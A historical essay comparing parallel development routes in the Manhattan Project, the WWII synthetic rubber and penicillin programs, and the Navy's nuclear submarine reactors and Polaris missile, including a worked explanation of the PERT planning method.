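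Wellerstein has argued that the date of the first bomb depended mainly on when the serious production program began. He thinks the Trinity device might have been ready in July 1944, a year earlier than it was, if British and American scientists had persuaded the US government in 1940 rather than 1941. He believes they could have done so because British scientists were already convinced. However, the British committee made its formal recommendation only in July 1941, and an earlier American program would have started with less knowledge, particularly of plutonium, so it may have gained less than a full year.

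Even half that gain would have been several times larger than the seven weeks in the uranium example. The earlier delay also came when the project was cheap. By Ord's count, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before its major commitment in late 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Building more plants in parallel could not recover the months the government had spent deciding whether to build any.

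### Why the second route was still worth having

The second route was mainly insurance, and much of its value came from how little the two bombs had in common by late 1944. They used different materials, made in different plants, and were assembled differently. A leaking barrier at K-25 could not stop plutonium production at Hanford, and the uranium gun did not depend on achieving an even implosion. The two bombs had been more alike before the plutonium gun failed, because both were gun designs.

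Views of which route was the backup varied by person and over time. Lenfle describes the plutonium program as a backup for uranium when it began. Yet many weapon designers at Los Alamos looked down on the uranium gun as a hedge in case the plutonium bomb failed, according to a talk by Wellerstein covered in Sandia Lab News (2024). By late 1945 they considered the gun bomb obsolete, but within months, as the Hanford reactors ran into trouble, the military wanted it in the stockpile.

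The small implosion group of 1943 was probably the best value for money in the project. By Ord's figures, Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the total cost, and the early implosion work was a small part of that. If Oppenheimer had waited for the plutonium gun to fail before starting work on implosion, the laboratory would have begun in July 1944 without the previous year's experiments, staff or calculations. Hanford's plutonium would then very likely have still been unused when the war ended. The implosion backup therefore saved the plutonium route perhaps months, although plutonium did almost nothing to bring forward the date of the first bomb.

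## Wartime rubber and penicillin, 1940–1945

James Conant, the Harvard president who argued in May 1942 against choosing too early among five ways of making material for the atomic bomb, spent part of that summer working on the rubber shortage. A few months earlier, Japan had overrun the plantations of Southeast Asia, cutting off 97% of the American supply (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). By that summer, the government was funding two main routes to synthetic rubber, one starting from grain and the other from petroleum. There were also two possible routes to penicillin, since companies could grow the mold that makes it or chemists could try to synthesize the molecule. Both rubber routes worked during the war, about a year apart, but chemists did not synthesize penicillin until 1957.

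### Where the butadiene came from

Most of the synthetic rubber was Buna S, which German chemists had developed for tires. It consists of long chains of two small molecules, butadiene and styrene, in a ratio of about three to one. The program therefore needed three kinds of plant, one for each ingredient and one for joining them. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was little experience making it and no existing supply to divert.

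In September 1942 the butadiene plants were further behind schedule than the other two kinds, so they were on the critical path. Each ton of butadiene that arrived late delayed roughly a ton of rubber.

Butadiene is a gas with four carbon atoms in each molecule. In the grain route, distillers ferment grain into alcohol, which has two carbon atoms, and a chemical plant then joins the molecules in pairs while removing water and hydrogen. The petroleum route starts with molecules that have four carbon atoms, butylene from oil refineries or butane from natural gas, and strips hydrogen from them. Field reports that the petroleum plants cost more to build, needed more complex engineering and relied on untested processes. Their advantage was cheaper raw material in the long run.

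Alcohol, too, had already been used to make rubber. The Soviet Union had been producing synthetic rubber for more than ten years, and Solo (1959) notes in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, that its butadiene came from grain. In February 1942 the Soviet government offered to exchange technical information, but American officials did not take it up on the offer.

### Farm senators and oil companies

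Standard Oil of New Jersey drew up the first American plan for a synthetic rubber industry. The company held American rights to Buna S through a patent-sharing deal with the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben, and in January 1939 its executives began urging the armed services to prepare for a rubber cutoff. Their plan was to make all the butadiene from petroleum. Field thinks the company wanted a postwar market for its refinery byproducts, and that this interest put the war effort at risk. Solo judges the companies less harshly, writing that they had done the research and pushed for action while officials held back, and that the government had no plan of its own.

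Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, doubted that the country needed synthetic rubber plants. He canceled the program in February 1941 and later allowed a much smaller one. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, builders had not started any butadiene plants. Officials then repeatedly raised the target, from 400,000 tons of rubber a year in January 1942 to 800,000 in April.

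As late as March 1942, the plan was to take almost all the butadiene from petroleum. Farmers had built up huge surpluses during the Depression, and senators from farm states wanted the program to use them. Minnesota legislators also saw synthetic rubber as a market for their state's crops, as shown by the title of Simonson, Dietz and colleagues' report, *Synthetic Rubber as an Outlet for Minnesota Farm Products*. According to Time's *The Die Is Cast*, the farm bloc was convinced that big business had been shutting it out.

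Planners had left alcohol out partly because advisers told them there was none to spare, since explosives makers also needed it. That spring the Senate's Gillette Committee took up the question, and officials found distilling capacity they had overlooked. In May they raised the alcohol quota from 40,000 to 220,000 tons a year and dropped some planned butane plants to make room. Jones gave the senators all the credit for getting alcohol into the program. He told Conant and his colleagues that he had not known anyone could make rubber from it.

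The program therefore got its second large route through political pressure, with little technical comparison. Solo complains more broadly that the government had nobody who could have made the comparison. It relied on one part-time technical adviser and on committees of company employees.

Petroleum also had a supply problem, because refineries needed butylene for both rubber and high-octane aviation fuel. For about five months after Pearl Harbor, Time reported, they seemed unable to supply enough for both. That pushed planners toward butane, although butane plants took much more steel and money.

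### The freeze of September 1942

In July Congress passed a bill to set up a separate agency to make rubber from farm alcohol. Roosevelt vetoed it on August 6 and asked the financier Bernard Baruch to lead a quick survey of the whole rubber question, with Conant and Karl Compton, the president of MIT. They reported five weeks later.

In their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942), Conant, Compton and Baruch calculated that the United States would have 631,000 tons of natural rubber to use by the end of 1943. Military and other essential needs came to 842,000 tons, not counting tires for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the gap of 211,000 tons.

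The existing plan called for enough butadiene to make 705,000 tons of Buna S a year. Alcohol would supply 242,000 tons of that and Standard Oil's butylene process 283,000. The rest would come from two butane processes, high-temperature cracking of oils, and a combination of cracking and butylene. The committee's experts judged that all of these would eventually work. They also looked at many processes outside the program and thought some were promising.

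Even so, the committee would accept a new process in place of an old one only on proof that the change would yield more rubber in the coming months, writing that "in war one cannot wait upon perfection." It found no process that met this test.

The hardest case was "quick butadiene", a method that used refinery equipment left idle by the wartime drop in gasoline sales and could start producing in six months. Its backers wanted it to replace some of the planned butadiene plants, and the committee asked why they had not spoken up months earlier. The committee recommended adding 100,000 tons a year of quick butadiene to the existing plan, to fill the gap in early 1943 and to insure against trouble elsewhere.

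Conant had given similar advice about the bomb. But the rubber committee was also trying to stop arguments about processes from delaying the plants, and it did not apply the freeze to work that could wait. It proposed one more grain plant, to be started about six months later. By then materials would be easier to get, and engineers would know more about two newer grain processes, one of them from an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. If the country had enough rubber by then, the government could cancel the plant.

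The committee took yet another approach to the joining step. Four large rubber companies had each designed their own plant, but in May officials had ordered a single standard design to save materials. That design was a compromise among the four, and nobody had ever run a plant built to it. The committee recommended rushing one standard plant to completion to see how it worked, while letting each company use its own design for later expansion if it preferred.

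Solo criticizes the freeze. He points out that the committee condemned the program's lack of technical judgment but then ruled out any further technical choice, which left its proposed experts with little to decide. The objection is good in principle, but how much it matters depends on whether a better choice was still available that September. The plants' record suggests that one may have been.

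### Which plants delivered

In Time's *Here Comes Synthetic*, Firestone claimed that its Louisiana plant, which used butadiene made from petroleum, had produced its first rubber 24 hours before a rival plant at Institute, West Virginia, which used butadiene made from alcohol. But the army needed millions of tires, and the two routes soon differed widely in how much rubber they produced.

In *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, the working paper that preceded his article, Field (2025) lists when each main butadiene plant started and how much it had made by the end of June 1944. The last column below compares that output with what each plant would have made had it run at rated capacity from the start of its first month.

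| Source | Started | Rated capacity (tons a year) | Output to June 1944 (tons) | Share of rated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | February 1943 | 80,000 | 151,190 | 133% |
| Petroleum | April 1943 | 30,000 | 22,210 | 59% |
| Petroleum | May 1943 | 15,000 | 20,600 | 118% |
| Alcohol | July 1943 | 80,000 | 95,380 | 119% |
| Alcohol | August 1943 | 60,000 | 74,800 | 136% |
| Petroleum | February 1944 | 100,000 | 18,180 | 44% |
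| Petroleum | April 1944 | 50,000 | 3,580 | 29% |
| Petroleum | August 1944 | 55,000 | – | – |

(Field's text puts the first completed butadiene plant in April 1943 rather than February. The earlier date fits better with the West Virginia Encyclopedia, which has the Institute complex shipping rubber on March 31.)

The three alcohol plants made 321,370 of the 425,360 tons of butadiene produced by the end of June 1944, or about three-quarters, though they had accounted for only about a third of capacity in the 1942 plan. The four petroleum plants then running made 64,570 tons, and the remaining roughly 39,000 tons presumably came from smaller sources, such as converted refineries. The table understates the performance of the two newest petroleum plants, because every plant runs badly in its first months, but they were still a year behind the first alcohol plant.

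Field attributes the gap to the alcohol plants' simpler engineering and smaller material needs. The petroleum plants had to compete with aviation fuel, the bomb plants and other urgent programs for valves, pumps and heat exchangers.

Conant and his colleagues had expected 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if everything went to schedule, and fewer than 200,000 if construction slipped by four months. Output that year was 182,259 tons, up from 3,721 in 1942, according to PSLC, a teaching website about polymers. It rose to 670,268 tons in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. The committee's own additions can have contributed little to the early growth. In mid-1943 Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that 250,000 tons of annual capacity would be running within the month, all of which dated from before the committee.

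With hindsight, more alcohol plants would have been a better bet in September 1942 than some of the petroleum plants. The three alcohol plants opened between nine and fifteen months after officials raised the alcohol quota. Similar plants approved that September might have opened between June and December 1943, while the three largest petroleum plants opened between February and August 1944. The committee could not have known how late the petroleum plants would be. The country also may not have had enough alcohol, since the committee thought the program already needed another 100 million gallons a year of distilling capacity.

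### How much time the alcohol route saved

Without the alcohol plants, the program would have had about 104,000 tons of butadiene by the end of June 1944. The five main petroleum plants had a combined capacity of 250,000 tons a year, so even at full output from then on, they would have needed about 15 months to replace what the alcohol plants had made. The alcohol plants probably saved less time than that, because planners had canceled butane plants in favor of alcohol, and those would have produced some butadiene by then. However, the butane plants needed more steel and might have been as late as the other petroleum plants. An estimate of several months to a year seems reasonable, which is much more than any time the second route to the bomb saved in producing the first weapon.

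Field doubts that the Normandy invasion could have gone ahead in June 1944 without rubber made from alcohol. Whether it could have depends partly on how much more the government could have cut civilian driving, which it had already restricted with gasoline rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour.

He also argues that the program would have been faster and cheaper if it had concentrated on alcohol from the start, and that the war effort may not have needed petroleum butadiene at all. The output figures make this persuasive, but the argument assumes that distillers could have supplied all the alcohol without leaving the explosives plants short, and that planners could have known in 1940 which route would be late. The planners did have some warning from the Soviet experience and from Standard Oil's trouble in the 1930s, when its process for making butadiene from oil worked but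 cost far too much.

By the time the large petroleum plants opened, the supply of butadiene no longer limited production. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost all products, and the blends took longer to process. From January to August 1944, the capacity of the mills that mixed the rubber limited the output of finished goods. As the stock of natural rubber fell to 93,650 tons at the end of the year, synthetic rubber piled up because there was too little natural rubber to blend with it.

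The slower petroleum route was a poor investment for getting tires to the army in 1943, but a good one for a country that wanted to make its own rubber after the war, when grain surpluses no longer made alcohol cheap. The government shut down the alcohol-based plant at Institute in 1946, while petroleum became the main raw material of a large private industry. American butadiene production reached 2.7 billion pounds in 1965, according to *1,3-Butadiene*, a profile by the federal health agency ATSDR. That is about 1.2 million long tons, nearly three times what the whole wartime program made before July 1944.

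An earlier start would have helped both routes. Officials told Roosevelt in September 1940 that a synthetic rubber plant would take about 18 months to build. Had construction begun that winter, the first large plants could have been running by the summer of 1942, more than half a year earlier than they were. Field estimates that buying natural rubber while it was still available, and stockpiling as much as the program produced during the war, would have cost $780 million, including storage, compared with more than $2 billion for building and running the synthetic plants.

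The government tried a third source, guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, had recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of it, but nobody acted on his report. Congress funded a planting program in March 1942. Guayule takes four years to mature, so planting more land could have increased the harvest but not sped it up. Growers eventually plowed most of the crop under.

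### Penicillin in bottles and in tanks

Penicillin was also hard to produce in large quantities. Alexander Fleming had noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria around it, and by 1941 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey had purified enough of the active substance to treat a few patients. They grew the mold by surface culture, in which it forms a mat on a shallow layer of liquid. The mold needs air, so making the liquid deeper does not help. Making ten times as much penicillin this way takes roughly ten times as many bottles or pans, along with people to fill, sterilize and empty them.

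In deep-tank fermentation, the mold grows throughout a tank of several thousand gallons while pumps force sterile air into the liquid and paddles stir it. One tank can replace thousands of bottles, but a few stray bacteria can ruin the whole batch by making an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Early strains also grew poorly when submerged.

Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley brought the mold to the United States in the summer of 1941. Much of the work to increase yields took place at the Agriculture Department's laboratory in Peoria, which was also developing a way to make butadiene from grain. Andrew Moyer fed the mold there with corn steep liquor, a syrupy waste from making cornstarch, and got about ten times as much penicillin. In 1943 the laboratory found a more productive mold on a cantaloupe from a local market. Other laboratories exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet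 light and kept the best mutants. By about the end of the war, these mutants produced a few hundred times as much penicillin per milliliter as the Oxford cultures had.

A better strain or broth raised the output of every penicillin tank already running, without the steel and months of construction that a new plant required. Butadiene plants had no equivalent improvement, although some did exceed their rated capacity.

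Companies kept surface culture in bottles going while they learned to run the tanks, and it supplied most of the penicillin that doctors tested in 1942 and 1943. The rubber committee hoped quick butadiene would fill a similar gap. In March 1944 Pfizer, a Brooklyn company that already made citric acid by fermentation, opened a plant in a converted ice factory with fourteen tanks of about 7,500 gallons each. American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to nearly 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945.

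### The synthesis that missed the war

Many chemists expected to synthesize penicillin from ordinary chemicals, which would make it unnecessary to grow unpredictable mold in vats. They had already learned to synthesize vitamins and sulfa drugs, and penicillin is a small molecule. The American and British governments coordinated a secret effort that, by the usual count, involved more than a thousand chemists in 39 laboratories.

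The main difficulty was that the chemists did not know penicillin's structure. They disagreed over two possibilities until 1945, when the Oxford crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin and her colleagues determined the structure with X-rays. At the center of the molecule is a strained ring of four atoms, called a beta-lactam, that breaks easily. Most of the reactions that might have closed the ring would also have destroyed it. One American group obtained a trace of synthetic penicillin, far too little to use as a drug. More chemists could try more reactions, but most of them faced the same problem of the fragile ring, so their failures were far from independent.

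The effort to synthesize penicillin probably did little direct harm to the war effort. The tank plants were short of suitable equipment, good strains and people who understood fermentation, and organic chemists could not have supplied much of that. The indirect harm may have been larger. Some companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because they expected cheap synthetic penicillin within a year or two. It is hard to say how many months of delay this caused, because the same companies also had technical reasons to wait until yields improved.

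Synthesizing penicillin was sensible insurance in 1942, when nobody had shown that deep-tank fermentation would work on a large scale. Each improvement in the mold weakened the case for synthesis, because a synthetic process had to be cheaper than fermentation as well as work. Petroleum butadiene did not have to compete on cost during the war. The rubber plants could use butadiene from any source, and for most of 1943 they needed all they could get, so even a late and expensive route added to the supply.

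John Sheehan, an MIT chemist who had worked on the wartime project, announced a full synthesis of penicillin in 1957, using a reagent that closed the ring gently, at room temperature. By then, fermentation was so cheap that no company had reason to adopt his process for ordinary penicillin.

The wartime teams had also worked out most of the chemistry of the penicillin molecule, which later helped researchers develop new drugs. *The Chemistry of Penicillin* collected their results in 1949. Sheehan's work and a discovery by researchers at the British company Beecham then showed how to attach new side chains to the molecule's core. From about 1960, companies grew the core in tanks and chemists altered it to make drugs such as methicillin, for bacteria that had become resistant to ordinary penicillin, and ampicillin, which works against a wider range of infections.

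## Submarine reactors and the Polaris missile, 1948–1960

After the war Philip Abelson, whose steam-heated columns had helped enrich uranium for the first bomb, returned to the work the Navy had originally paid him to do, designing a reactor for submarines. His 1946 report proposed cooling the reactor with liquid metal and called the submarine an "ideal carrier and launcher of rocketed atomic bombs", as the U.S. Naval Institute (1970) recounts. The Navy filed the report away. By the end of 1960, after two crash programs, it had a nuclear submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles aboard. To deal with technical doubt, the reactor program carried two rival designs through to full-size ships, while the missile program, Polaris, settled early on one kind of missile and funded alternatives only for some of its parts.

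### Water or sodium

Submarines of the Second World War ran on batteries when submerged and recharged them with diesel engines, which needed air, whereas a reactor needs none. In August 1949 the Navy formally asked for a nuclear propulsion plant by 1955, and Captain Hyman Rickover, the engineer in charge, took this to mean a submarine ready for sea on January 1, 1955. To get others to accept the date, he used his second post, in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled reactors. He could tell the Navy that the Commission would have a reactor ready and that the Navy would be embarrassed to have no hull for it (Hewlett and Duncan, *Nuclear Navy*, 1974).

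The Navy also had a non-nuclear route to a fast submarine, a "closed-cycle" engine that would burn fuel underwater with oxygen carried on board. In 1950 Congress authorized one nuclear submarine and one closed-cycle submarine, but the Navy dropped the closed-cycle route before building its submarine. Rickover's group also studied gas-cooled reactors and set them aside by the summer of 1950, which left two reactor designs.

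In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water slows the neutrons, as graphite did at Hanford, and carries away the heat. It then passes through tubes in a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water whose steam drives the turbines. Only the water that passes through the core is radioactive and needs heavy shielding.

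The other design used liquid sodium to carry the heat and beryllium to slow the neutrons partway. Sodium conducts heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without pressurization, so the plant could make hotter steam and get more work out of it. Engineers could also move the sodium with electromagnetic pumps, which have no moving parts to leak. However, sodium is solid at room temperature, so the pipes need heating whenever the reactor is off. Sodium also reacts violently with water, and only the tube walls would separate the two in the steam generator.

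Radiation made repairs harder too. Rickover told Congress in 1957 that sodium in a reactor became 30,000 times as radioactive as water, and that this radioactivity had a half-life of 14.7 hours, compared with about eight seconds for water. At those rates, radioactivity falls by a factor of a thousand in about 80 seconds in water and six days in sodium.

### Why Rickover kept both

Westinghouse was developing the water reactor and General Electric the sodium reactor. Hewlett and Duncan write that Rickover would not choose one until he had solid engineering data against the other, even though this probably meant building a submarine for each. He also wanted two shipyards, but when he visited the Navy yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in January 1950, its officers said they could not spare the staff. Rickover used the commander's telephone to call the Electric Boat Company in Connecticut and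 ask whether it would consider building both submarines. The company said it would, and it became the builder for both routes, although it had never put a steam plant in a submarine.

By August 1950 Westinghouse's water reactor was clearly ahead of General Electric's sodium reactor. Rickover assigned the Westinghouse reactor to the first submarine, *Nautilus*, and General Electric's to the second, *Seawolf*. After that, the sodium reactor could help get the first nuclear submarine to sea sooner only if the water reactor failed or stalled.

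There was also an institutional reason to continue the sodium project. *Seawolf Tries Sodium* (Davis, 2017) reports that it began as a power reactor on land and, according to Rickover's testimony, became a submarine project because it had run into budget trouble. General Electric already had a laboratory, several years of sodium research and a building site. Rickover chose his two routes with this work already under way, and having a second team in need of work probably helped make a second route affordable.

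### Starting the ship before the prototype ran

Each reactor had a full-size prototype on land, inside a section of submarine hull. The conventional approach was to build a spread-out test reactor, then a compact prototype, then a submarine. Rickover skipped the first stage, so his engineers had to fit everything into a hull from the beginning. He also had Electric Boat start on the submarine long before the prototype was finished. His slogan was "Mark I equals Mark II". Mark I was the water-cooled prototype in Idaho, and Mark II was the reactor for *Nautilus*. In practice, Mark II included improvements that came too late for Mark I.

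The Navy's ship designers thought this reckless. If the prototype was complete in May 1952, they wanted four months to test it, then 12 to design the ship and 36 to build it, which would finish *Nautilus* in September 1956. In June 1950 they found they could compress this sequence to finish in June 1955, five months after Rickover's date.

By the planned dates, then, concurrency would save five to twenty months. It saved more because the prototype was late. Mark I first produced useful power on May 31, 1953, at least a year later than those plans called for. If work on the ship had waited for the prototype, the ship would have been delayed by the same amount and completed between mid-1956 and the fall of 1957. *Nautilus* left on its first sea trials on January 17, 1955, so by this estimate the overlap saved between a year and a half and more than two and a half years.

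| | Water reactor, *Nautilus* | Sodium reactor, *Seawolf* |
|---|---|---|
| Keel laid | June 1952 | September 1953 |
| Land prototype running | March 1953 (useful power in May) | Spring 1955 |
| Prototype's first long run at high power | June 1953 | June 1955 |
| Submarine launched | January 1954 | July 1955 |
| First sea trials | January 1955 | Early 1957 |

The overlap succeeded because Mark I worked. In June 1953 Rickover extended a planned 24-hour test to about 100 hours, long enough to cross the Atlantic, and had the crew mark their imaginary position on a chart. After about 60 hours, instruments became erratic and a coolant pump began making strange noises, but he refused to stop because the reactor was in no danger. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a steam generator had also developed a few small leaks, and the Westinghouse engineers argued over whether to shut down but kept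 going.

### The leaks in *Seawolf*

A leak of that kind was a much bigger problem in the sodium plant. General Electric's engineers had designed steam-generator tubes with double walls and put mercury between the walls to detect leaks. Mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, would reveal a crack before sodium and water could meet. In July 1955, the month *Seawolf* was launched, traces of mercury turned up in the land prototype's sodium. Its superheaters, which heat the steam further before it reaches the turbines, were leaking by the end of the summer. The prototype did not run on both of its steam loops again until January 1956.

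By then Electric Boat was installing the same kind of equipment in *Seawolf*, and the schedule left no time to replace it. The yard had laid *Seawolf*'s keel about a year and a half before the sodium prototype ran, compared with nine months for *Nautilus*, so construction and reactor development overlapped longest for the reactor that engineers understood least. In August 1956, during a full-power run at the dock, the submarine's steam plant leaked too. The sodium-potassium alloy now used between the tube walls had escaped and helped crack the steam piping. Rickover told Congress that finding and repairing one small leak had taken three months of round-the-clock work.

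Electric Boat plugged the damaged tubes and bypassed the superheaters. This reduced the plant's power by about a fifth, but *Seawolf* could still reach roughly 90% of its intended speed. It joined the fleet in March 1957 and traveled more than 71,000 miles with its sodium-cooled reactor. In the fall of 1958 it stayed submerged for 60 days, according to *SSN 575 (Seawolf)*, a page from NR-HA, a historical association for the naval reactor program. The reactor was usable, but Rickover thought sodium too dangerous for a ship.

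Rickover had decided to replace the sodium reactor in November 1956, before *Seawolf* had gone to sea. The refit began in December 1958 and took until September 1960. It was possible partly through luck. The hull's shape had required a reactor compartment much larger than the sodium plant needed, so a water reactor fit inside. *Seawolf* then served until 1987, so most of what the Navy had spent on the ship was not wasted.

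### What the second reactor added

The sodium reactor did not speed up *Nautilus*. It may have delayed the submarine slightly, because in September 1950 the few designers at Electric Boat with security clearances were already overloaded with drawings for the water plant when they had to start thinking about the sodium plant.

The sodium reactor was insurance against the failure of the water reactor. General Electric and Electric Boat took about six and a half years to get from the first serious design work on the sodium prototype to *Seawolf*'s sea trials. If the water reactor had failed in Idaho in mid-1953, and work on sodium had begun only then, the Navy might not have had a nuclear submarine until about 1960, rather than early 1957. If the chance of such a failure was one in ten, the second route saved three or four months on average. Some failures would have stopped both submarines,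 such as Electric Boat being unable to fit a steam plant into a hull.

In June 1953 the water reactor ran successfully in the desert, and the sodium reactor lost most of its value as insurance. The yard would not lay *Seawolf*'s keel for another three months, so Rickover could still have canceled the submarine or ordered it with a water reactor. He had some reason to wait, since the water reactor had not yet been proven at sea and sodium still promised better performance. By January 1955 the water reactor had worked at sea, yet the sodium program kept its own plant and ship for nearly two more years. Hewlett and Duncan write that fixing the sodium plant's leaks would have been imperative if *Nautilus* had failed, and that its success made the effort unnecessary.

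The performance advantage also proved smaller than expected. NR-HA notes that hotter steam made better use of the reactor's heat, but intermediate-speed neutrons caused fission less efficiently, which offset the gain. The Mark A design needed more uranium than the water reactor for the same power.

One lasting result was a second laboratory. Rickover wanted Westinghouse to have a competitor in water reactors, so he moved General Electric's team onto one, even though an aide thought Westinghouse could have built it sooner and for less money. General Electric's reactor powered *Triton*, a radar submarine that put to sea in 1959, when new technology had already made radar submarines unnecessary. Westinghouse's next reactor became the standard for the fleet. Its designers had learned enough from *Nautilus* and its successors to skip the land prototype, which saved time and was possible only because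 the route was mature.

Rickover continued to pursue parallel designs, but on a smaller scale. When his staff could not agree which of two steam-generator designs was better for the next class of attack submarines, he used one in some of the ships and the other in the rest.

### From Jupiter to Polaris

The Navy's first plan for a ballistic missile at sea was to share the Army's Jupiter, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. In late 1955 the Navy set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn to make Jupiter work on ships by 1960 and on submarines by 1965. Liquid oxygen boils away unless kept extremely cold, so crews have to load it shortly before launch. A spill inside a submarine could be catastrophic.

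A solid-fuel rocket has its fuel and oxidizer already mixed into a rubbery block, so it can sit in its tube for months and fire within minutes. But solid fuels gave less thrust for their weight. The first solid version of Jupiter would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four.

Two advances removed that obstacle on paper. Chemists found that adding large amounts of powdered aluminum to solid fuel greatly increased its energy. Then, at a Navy study in the summer of 1956, Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory promised a one-megaton warhead light enough for a small missile within about five years. Carson Mark, from the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, thought half a megaton more realistic. The Navy could accept either yield, because both implied a missile of about 30,000 pounds, and a submarine could carry sixteen of those. In December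 1956 the Navy left the Jupiter program for the new missile, Polaris.

The Navy did not keep the liquid-fueled Jupiter as a fallback for submarines, so Polaris depended on a warhead that nobody had built. The Navy did guard against trouble in several components by developing alternatives. Engineers developed two ways to launch from underwater, one with the missile bare and one with it inside a shell that would peel away at the surface, and they worked on both compressed air and gas to push it out of the tube. To aim the missile, the crew had to know the submarine's position very accurately. The Navy started with a navigation system from MIT and took up another that North American Aviation had designed for an Air Force cruise missile.

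A second version of one part may cost far less than a second missile, but managers can pick the wrong parts to duplicate. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts Polaris, where managers concentrated on controlling the design process, with the Manhattan Project, where managers explored different solutions at the same time. The contrast fits the missile as a whole better than the launcher or the navigation system.

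### Accepting a shorter range

The first Polaris schedule called for submarines to carry a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles in 1963. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead across the world. The Navy offered to have Polaris ready in 1960 if the first version could have a range of 1,200 miles, and the Defense Department agreed that December.

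To get a submarine in time, Electric Boat took an attack submarine it had already begun, and designers added a section about 130 feet long in the middle for the missile tubes. The standard water reactor from Rickover's program drove it. The Navy ordered this ship, *George Washington*, at the end of 1957, almost 16 months before a Polaris test missile flew successfully. The first five test flights, between September 1958 and February 1959, all failed. One missile blew up on the pad, and another never turned onto its course because of a programming error. The sixth worked, in April 1959, and *George Washington* fired its first missile from underwater on July 20, 1960. (The Air Force was overlapping development and production in the same way for its own long-range missiles.)

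| Plan or version | Range (nautical miles) | Date on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter plan of 1955 | About 1,500 | January 1965 (planned) |
| First Polaris plan | 1,500 | 1963 (planned) |
| Polaris A-1 | 1,200 | November 1960 (first patrol) |
| Polaris A-2 | 1,500 | June 1962 (first patrol) |

The A-2 had the range the Navy had originally asked for, so the 19 months between the first patrols of the A-1 and the A-2 are a reasonable estimate of the time saved by accepting a shorter range at first. (Some references date the A-2's entry into service to late 1961, which would make the gap about a year.) The estimate could be a little high, because engineers working on the A-1 might otherwise have finished the A-2 sooner. But they also learned from the A-1's test failures, and without those lessons the A-2 might have taken longer.

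By these dates, Polaris reached the fleet at least 25 months earlier than first planned. The A-2 was at least six months ahead of that plan, presumably because of the extra money and the converted submarine. The other 19 months came from deploying a less capable missile before the A-2 was ready.

The A-1's shorter range left the submarines less sea to hide in. The area within 1,200 miles of a target is 64% of the area within 1,500, and since the land around an inland target takes up part of both, the submarines lost more than a third of the sea they could have fired from. They also had to patrol closer to the Soviet Union. The loss was temporary, because the Navy could fit later missiles with longer ranges in the same submarines. The A-1's warhead yielded about 600 kilotons, less than the megaton Teller had predicted. Some of the risk that the program had taken to save time became apparent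 only after the missiles were in service, when faults in the mechanism that armed this type of warhead forced the Navy to recall large numbers for modification.

### How PERT works

Polaris became famous among managers for a planning method called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. The Navy developed it in 1958 with Lockheed, which built the missile, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Booz Allen's *How PERT Transformed Project Management* describes an office struggling to track an estimated 250,000 components.

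Planners first draw the program as a network, in which each task is linked to the tasks that have to finish before it can start. For each task they then ask the engineers for three estimates: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

The formula gives the most likely time four times the weight of either extreme. Research tasks can run late by much more than they can finish early, so the expected time is usually longer than the most likely time.

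Suppose a small missile project has four tasks. One team designs a motor and then tests it, while another builds the guidance system. The flight trials can't start until the motor has been tested and the guidance system is built.

| Task | Can start after | *a* | *m* | *b* | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the motor | – | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| B. Test the motor | A | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
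| C. Build the guidance | – | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| D. Flight trials | B and C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The motor path, A–B–D, takes 5 + 6 + 3 = 14 months, and the guidance path, C–D, takes 10 + 3 = 13 months. A–B–D is therefore the critical path, and the guidance team has one month to spare. A planner who used only the most likely times would get 12 months for both paths and would not know which one to watch.

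PERT also estimates how widely each task's length may vary, taking (*b* – *a*)/6 as the standard deviation. By this estimate, the guidance has more than one chance in three of being finished after the motor. The trials can't start until both are finished, so if the two vary independently, the project will take nearly 15 months on average. The basic method gives 14 months because it adds up times along a single path and leaves out the chance that another path will take longer. The error is larger in networks with many paths of similar length.

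The results also depend on the accuracy of the three time estimates. Engineers may not know how long an unfamiliar task will take, and a contractor may have reasons to bias its estimates.

### Did PERT save years?

Navy officials and later many management textbooks credited PERT with bringing Polaris in early, often by a claimed two years. Sapolsky (1972) concluded in *The Polaris System Development* that PERT served as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it. Raborn's office had to satisfy Navy comptrollers, auditors and a Defense Department that might have wanted to review its decisions. Computers and colored charts suggested that everything was under control. In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), Sapolsky writes that it did not matter whether the parts of the management system worked or even existed, as long as the right people believed in them for a while.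 With the system's help, the office "won the battles for funds and priority".

Davies and Hobday, whom Laufer also quotes, go further, saying that PERT "was not actually used to build the system". They instead credit leadership, good management and shared commitment, whose effects are even harder to measure than PERT's.

The order of events counts against the larger claims for PERT. The Navy had switched to solid fuel in 1956, and by the end of 1957 it had accepted the shorter range and ordered the first submarine, all before PERT. Polaris beat its first schedule by only a little more than two years, so if PERT saved two of them, the shorter range, the converted submarine and the additional money saved hardly any time. Defenders could reply that the first schedule would have slipped without PERT, as schedules for new weapons often do. That is hard to rule out because nobody ran the program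 without it, but the 19 months between the two missiles is much firmer evidence than anything offered for the charts.

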